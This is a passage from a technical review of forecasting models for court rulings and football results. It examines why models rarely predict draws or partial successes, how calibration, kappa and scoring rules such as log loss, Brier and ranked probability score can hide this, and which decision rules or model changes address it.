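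The result also depends on whether a label describes a claim or a whole case. *ChJGBench* (2026) labels a case "partially upheld" if any claim partly succeeds or if different claims have different outcomes. With the shares from LexPilot, a case with three independent claims would be fully upheld 4.5% of the time, rejected 3.0% of the time and partially upheld 92.5% of the time. Claims in the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so the real share of partially upheld cases is lower. But the outcome that comes second for a single claim may easily be the most likely one for a whole case.

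Zhang and colleagues asked ten language models to predict the ruling on each claim. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. It penalises confusing full support with dismissal four times as heavily as an error of one step. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 0.646 when the description included all the important facts and 0.431 when it left some out.

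A model can score well on this measure without ever predicting a partial success. Suppose the three outcomes are equally common, and a model identifies every full success and dismissal correctly but splits the partial successes evenly between those two classes. Its average squared error is 1/3, and the error expected by chance is 5/3, so its kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. This is well above the best score in the study, even though the model's recall for the middle outcome is zero.

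Other overall scores can be just as uninformative. *Predicting Brazilian court decisions* (2019) reports an F1 score of 79.0% for 4,043 appeal rulings, some of them partly successful. The score fell to 74.1% after the researchers removed 1,549 of the appeals labelled "no", which had outnumbered the partial successes. The drop suggests that the common outcome had raised the first score, but neither score shows the recall for partial success. Readers would need separate results for each outcome, like those *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024) gives for a three-outcome task on Indian cases.

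Even a recall figure would need careful interpretation, because most of these models take as input text that judges wrote after deciding the case. Human reviewers found wording that revealed the outcome in 25.6% of the British test claims. A simple classifier that used only 200 such phrases did better than law PhD students who had the same summaries as the models. When Watson and colleagues removed the phrases and retrained their model, its score fell only slightly, so the summaries also contain other useful information. But someone deciding whether to bring a claim has no such summary, so a model's recall for partial success could be quite different at that stage.

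## Detecting the limit and choosing by another rule

When a model never ranks the draw first, four checks can show whether it has a fault. They cover what the model's form allows, how much its draw forecasts vary, how accurate those forecasts are where draws should be common, and how they compare with a better-informed forecast. Checking calibration over all matches can't replace these four checks. Someone who only needs different picks can keep the model and change the rule for choosing them.

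### Why overall calibration misses the fault

Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, fitted a Dixon-Coles model to Serie A and tested it on 2,660 matches from the seven seasons up to 2025–26, using only earlier results for each forecast. Pitcan compared the model with closing prices (the last odds before kickoff, with the margin removed) and with a baseline that gives every match the base rates so far. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, in percentage points.

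| Forecaster | Calibration error, draws | Calibration error, home wins | Log loss | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing prices | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.962 | 54.8% |
| Dixon-Coles | 1.51 | 2.08 | 0.986 | 53.4% |
| Base rates | 1.02 | 1.64 | 1.085 | 40.6% |

The base-rate forecaster is better calibrated than the Dixon-Coles model for all three outcomes, although it uses no information about the teams. It always ranks a home win first, so its recall for draws is zero. A calibration test groups matches by their forecast, and within each group, draw probabilities that are too low for some matches offset those that are too high for others.

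Pitcan also measured whether the home-win probabilities were too extreme or not extreme enough. A slope of 1 means neither, and a slope above 1 means not extreme enough. The slope was 0.995 for the Dixon-Coles model and 1.103 for the market, so the model's probabilities were more reliable at face value. But the market's forecasts varied more from match to match and had the better average score in all seven seasons.

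To test whether the model added any information to the market's forecasts, Pitcan combined the two in a weighted geometric mean, with weights fitted to earlier data. The model's weight was 0.000. A version based on shots on target got a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, but also got zero when combined with the market.

Better information can make calibration worse. In *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026), adding market prices to a model raised its resolution from 0.0826 to 0.0848, but also raised its calibration penalty from 0.0006 to 0.0010. The forecasts improved overall because resolution rose by more than the penalty did.

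Pitcan's slopes cover only home wins, and the study doesn't report how often the model or the market ranked a draw first. So its results don't show whether the model failed to rank a draw first when it should have.

### Check what the form allows

The first check doesn't require match results. For the model families in earlier sections, it compares the model with a known threshold: ln 2 for the half-width of an ordered logit, 1 for Davidson's tie parameter, and about 1.76 total expected goals for independent Poisson counts. For a softmax classifier, the check requires solving the linear program.

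For any other model, an analyst can check whether the draw ever ranks first by maximising its lead, which is its probability minus the larger of the two win probabilities. Maximising the draw's probability alone isn't enough, because a draw at 38% still ranks below a win at 45%. Without a usable formula, the analyst can search over inputs, starting with real fixtures and then trying invented ones. Finding one input with a positive lead proves that the draw can rank first, but a failed search doesn't prove that it can't. It helps to record separately whether any real fixture has a positive lead, because a draw that leads only for inputs that never occur will never be the top prediction in practice.

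### Check recall and spread

A calibrated model's own forecasts imply what its recall should be:

expected recall = (share of matches where the draw comes first × average draw probability in those matches) / overall draw rate.

If a model ranks the draw first in 5% of matches, gives it an average probability of 38% in those matches, and a quarter of all matches are drawn, the expected recall for draws is 7.6%. A recall near 8% would therefore not indicate a fault.

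*Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports that no method it compares exceeds 37% accuracy on draws, and treats this as a weakness. If that figure means recall, it is high. Assume the same 25% draw rate and the same 38% average draw probability in matches where the model ranks the draw first. A calibrated model would then have to rank the draw first in 24% of all matches to reach 37% recall.

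Accuracy on the question "draw or not?" can't replace recall, because a model that never predicts a draw is still right about 75% of the time. Pitcan found this problem in his own 2018 study of Serie A, which had reported accuracies of up to 72.9% for away wins. A model that never predicted an away win would have scored 72.5%.

The spread of the draw forecasts shows whether the model distinguishes likely draws from unlikely ones. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, measured this spread for a Poisson model on 384 Champions League group matches, 96 of them drawn. Skill is the percentage reduction in squared error compared with always forecasting the base rate.

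| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the forecasts | 23.6 points | 5.7 points | 20.7 points |
| Average forecast when the result occurred, minus the average when it didn't | 24.2 points | 2.0 points | 20.5 points |
| Skill | 24.8% | 1.4% | 21.2% |

The average draw forecast was about 21%, so 1/3 is more than two standard deviations above it. Bookmakers' odds for the same matches did little better, with a difference of 2.9 points and a skill of 3.0% for draws. The Poisson formula is therefore probably not the main reason the draw forecasts vary so little.

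The model had a separate fault. It gave draws an average probability of 21%, but 25% of matches were drawn. Raising every draw forecast by 4 points would correct the average, but most of the forecasts would still be well below 1/3.

### Check the groups where draws should be common

The next check compares forecasts with results in sets of matches that should have many draws. These could include final group-stage matches in which a draw suits both teams, second legs in which one side needs only a draw, and matches with few expected goals. In the draw-prone group of the opening section's 1,000 matches, the forecast probability of a draw is 27.6%, but 60% of the matches are drawn.

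The groups must depend only on what a forecaster could know before kickoff. Matches level at half-time often end in draws, but a pre-match model can't use the half-time score. The analyst should also define the groups before looking at the results, since about one in twenty groups with sound forecasts will fail a test at the 5% level by chance.

Detecting an error of realistic size takes a lot of data. If a model gives draws a 28% probability in a group of matches where the true rate is 35%, finding this error with 80% reliability takes about 335 matches. Failing the test shows only that the model lacks some information about that group. If the true rate is 31%, the model needs correcting, but it still shouldn't rank the draw first.

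### Compare where the market puts the draw first

The last check is to count how many matches were drawn among those where a market or a more flexible model has the draw as favourite. Suppose the average draw probability in these matches is 40% in the market and 28% in the model. A draw rate near 40% means the model has a fault, and a rate near 28% means the market overrates draws. Telling the two apart takes about 116 matches. A league with four such matches a season would take 29 seasons to produce that many, so the analyst will need to pool several competitions.

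A comparison over all matches would barely show the fault, as with Hvattum's comparison of ordered and nominal models. If the market's forecast of 30/40/30 is right and the model's is 36/28/36, the model's expected log loss is 0.033 higher for that match. Averaged over a season of 380 matches with four such cases, the difference is 0.00035 per match, about one seventieth of the gap between Pitcan's model and the closing prices.

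Correcting for overrated outsiders when turning odds into probabilities can make the draw probabilities too low. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* found this tendency in the Shin method that Pitcan used, but not in the simpler method of dividing each raw probability by the total of all three. Both methods keep the three results in the same order, so the choice between them affects the draw's probability but not which matches have the draw as favourite.

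### Likeliest result or smallest expected error

The best pick from a forecast of 40% home win, 25% draw and 35% away win depends on the penalty for each error. If every wrong pick has the same penalty, the best choice is the most likely result, a home win. Suppose instead that the penalty is the number of steps between the pick and the result on the scale home win, draw, away win. The draw is then the best choice, because its expected penalty is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a home win and 1.05 for an away win.

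| Pick | Calculation | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 | 0.95 |
| Draw | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 | 0.75 |
| Away win | 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 | 1.05 |

The draw is now the best pick. Changing it to a home win would reduce the error by one step if the home side won and increase it by one step otherwise, so the change helps only if the home side has more than a 50% chance of winning. The same applies to an away win, so the draw is the best pick whenever neither side is above 50%. A centre candidate beats both rivals head-to-head under the same condition. This rule picks the median outcome, while the usual rule picks the mode.

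Weinberger, Cugliari and Le Cain (2025), in *Prédiction optimale pour un modèle ordinal à covariables fonctionnelles*, compare the two rules in an ordered model. The distance rule picks the category that contains the model's central estimate, μ, so it doesn't need the probabilities. With a half-width of 0.51, an ordered logit never has the draw as its likeliest outcome, but the distance rule picks the draw whenever μ is between −0.51 and 0.51. Weinberger and colleagues wanted to predict which of four tints a wearer would choose for electronic glasses. A lens one shade too dark is a smaller mistake than one three shades too dark, so distance is a sensible measure of error there.

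A penalty that is smaller for near misses is usually wrong for a football pick, even though home win, draw and away win have a natural order. Someone who bets on a draw loses the whole stake if the home side wins, and a contest that counts correct results gives no credit for being one step away.

Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, point out that an ordered scale has no natural distances, although researchers commonly number the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on. The median doesn't depend on this numbering. If error is measured in league points, with 3 for a home win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, then under a 40/25/35 forecast the expected error is 1.55 for predicting a home win, 1.15 for a draw and 1.45 for a defeat, so the draw is still the best prediction.

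Squared error, by contrast, depends on the spacing of the codes, because the mean minimizes expected squared error, as *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains. If a home win, a draw and an away win are coded as 1, 0 and −1, a forecast of 60/25/15 has a mean of 0.45. The nearest result is a draw, even though the home side has a 60% chance of winning.

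A forecaster can also give a set of results instead of one. The smallest set that covers at least 70% of the 40/25/35 forecast is "home win or away win", which leaves out the draw between them. Haas and colleagues argue that sets on an ordered scale shouldn't have such gaps. In their example, some doctors expect a cancer patient to survive less than a year and others expect more than five. A set containing only those two extremes would make the uncertainty look much smaller than it is. But for a bettor, "either side to win" is a reasonable set.

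### Unequal rewards and forced draws

The same calculation works for any set of penalties, without changing the model. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to multiply each choice's penalty under every outcome by that outcome's probability, add up the results for each choice, and take the choice with the lowest total.

Prediction games use this to encourage players to pick draws. According to Kicktipp's *Valuable tips for the point rules settings*, its standard scoring gives 2 points for any correct result, so it makes sense to pick almost only wins. An alternative gives 2 points for a home win and 4 for a draw or an away win. Kicktipp puts the usual frequencies at roughly 50%, 25% and 25%, so under this alternative all three picks earn an average of 1 point in a typical match. For the Grêmio forecast of 50/29.2/20.8, the draw would be the best pick even though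 a home win is more likely. It would earn an average of 1.17 points, compared with 1.00 for a home win and 0.83 for an away win (ignoring bonuses for exact scores and goal differences).

Prizes can distort choices too. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a university forecasting tournament and warns against giving the whole prize to the winner. Near the end, players just behind the leader would gain by exaggerating their forecasts, because honest forecasts are unlikely to close the gap.

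Without such rewards, forcing more draw picks lowers accuracy. Each switch to a draw lowers the chance of a correct pick by the difference between the top probability and the draw's probability, which is 15 points for a 40/25/35 forecast. If an analyst switches 95 picks to draws in a 380-match season, and the draw is only 10 points behind in each of those matches, the expected loss is 9.5 correct picks, or 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

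*A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) shows a larger trade-off in simulated data with one rare class. Giving that class more weight in training raised its recall from 0.15 to 0.69 and lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.68. The paper presents the weighted model as better because the average recall of the two classes rose from 0.57 to 0.69. This reason holds only if the user values recall equally in both classes.

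Weighting also distorts the probabilities. If every draw counts twice in training, a forecast of 40% home win, 25% draw and 35% away win becomes 32%, 40% and 28%. The draw now ranks first, but only a quarter of such matches will be drawn. An analyst could get the same picks from the original forecast by rewarding a correct draw twice as much as a correct home or away win.

The evidence on rare classes mostly favours changing the decision rule first. SMOTE, a popular method, adds artificial examples of a rare class to the training data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) finds that it usually raises recall at the default cut-off but doesn't generally make a model better at ranking cases. It also finds that moving the cut-off gives a better balance of recalls. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) tested 45 tasks and found that moving the cut-off improved the F1 score in 138 of 180 comparisons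 and worsened it in 31. Adding SMOTE raised the average gain from 0.059 to 0.076, but its benefit was large for neural networks and practically zero for logistic regression.

### What each score rewards

Accuracy depends only on the top prediction, so a draw forecast of 30% scores the same as one of 3% if a home win comes first in both. Log loss uses the probability assigned to the actual result. The Brier score and the ranked probability score use all three probabilities.

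The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the three probabilities. The ranked probability score does the same for cumulative probabilities, here "home win" and "home win or draw". The error in the second is the same size as the error in the away win's probability, so the formulas are

Brier = (p_H − o_H)² + (p_D − o_D)² + (p_A − o_A)²

RPS = ½ × [(p_H − o_H)² + (p_A − o_A)²],

where p is the forecast and o is 1 for the actual result and 0 for the others. The draw has no term of its own in the ranked probability score. The table scores the 40/25/35 forecast for each possible result, with lower numbers better except in the accuracy column.

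| Result | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1 | 0.916 | 0.545 | 0.241 |
| Draw | 0 | 1.386 | 0.845 | 0.141 |
| Away win | 0 | 1.050 | 0.645 | 0.291 |

If the match is drawn, this forecast gets its best ranked probability score and its worst log loss and Brier score. All three scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, but they penalise particular errors differently. Suppose one forecast puts the draw 5 points too low and each win 2.5 points too high, and another wrongly moves 5 points from one win to the other. Near 40/25/35, log loss penalises the first error about as much as the second, the Brier score three quarters as much, and the ranked probability score only a quarter as much. The ranked probability score therefore penalises a model only lightly for overlooking draw-prone matches.

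The ranked probability score owes much of its popularity in football to Constantinou and Fenton's *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*. They argue that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is, because a team that is one goal behind needs one goal to draw and two to win. In one of their examples, one model forecasts a home win, draw and away win at 50%, 45% and 5%, another forecasts them at 55%, 10% and 35%, and the home side wins. They consider the first forecast better because it gave the home side a lower chance of losing. The first forecast also has the better ranked probability score (0.126 against 0.163), but the second does better on log loss and the Brier score.

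Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result can't show which forecast was better, since that depends on the true probabilities. If a home win had been certain, the ranked probability score would still prefer the forecast that gave a home win less probability, because that forecast put 45% on a draw, even though a draw couldn't happen. Someone who wants to bet that the home side won't lose should score that yes-or-no forecast separately.

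Wheatcroft then ran simulations based on odds for 39,343 English matches. In each, one forecaster knew the true probabilities and another had slightly wrong ones, and Wheatcroft measured how often each score identified the first. Log loss did so most often. The Brier score beat the ranked probability score when the wrong forecasts were close to the truth, but the two did not clearly differ when the errors were larger. This is good evidence for log loss, but real forecasters never know the true probabilities, and Wheatcroft leaves open which score chooses best between two imperfect models.

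MacKay raises a similar objection to the Brier score. If the favourite wins, a forecast of 50/30/20 scores better than one of 55/45/0, although the second gave the actual result a higher probability. Log loss avoids this, but it gives an infinite penalty to any forecast that gave the actual result zero probability.

Researchers still disagree about which score to use. Pitcan uses the ranked probability score as the main measure, and *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) calls it the conventional choice for ordered results in sport. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) puts log loss first, in a version that scores home win, draw and away win as three yes-or-no questions. Reporting the draw's score separately, as Foulley did, is the best way to find out whether a model handles draws well.

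### Which repairs need a new model

A decision rule uses only the forecast, so it must make the same pick in every match with the same forecast. The strength-only model gives the same forecast for all 1,000 matches, so a rule that picks a draw in one must pick a draw in all of them. That would reduce correct picks from 362 to 276. Identifying the 100 draw-prone matches requires a new input.

| What the checks find | Repair | New model? |
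|---|---|---|
| The form keeps the draw from leading, but some identifiable matches have the draw as the likeliest result | A different formula, or a draw parameter that varies by match | Yes |
| The draw can lead, but the model gives the same forecast to matches with different draw rates | An input that separates them | Yes |
| Draw probabilities are too low by a similar amount everywhere | Re-estimating one constant for draws | No, only an adjustment |
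| The probabilities are sound, but errors have unequal costs | Choosing by expected cost | No |
| The probabilities are sound, and better-informed forecasts seldom put the draw first | None | No |

Some changes to the formula help only if they vary by match. These include diagonal inflation and the zero-inflated Skellam model that Macrì-Demartino and colleagues describe, which adds probability to a goal difference of zero.

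Where distance is the right measure of error, it usually does not need to be built into training. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) reports that models trained on log loss gave better estimates of uncertainty than models trained on losses designed for ordered categories. An analyst can therefore train on log loss and apply the median rule afterwards, which also leaves the probabilities available to users who weigh errors differently.
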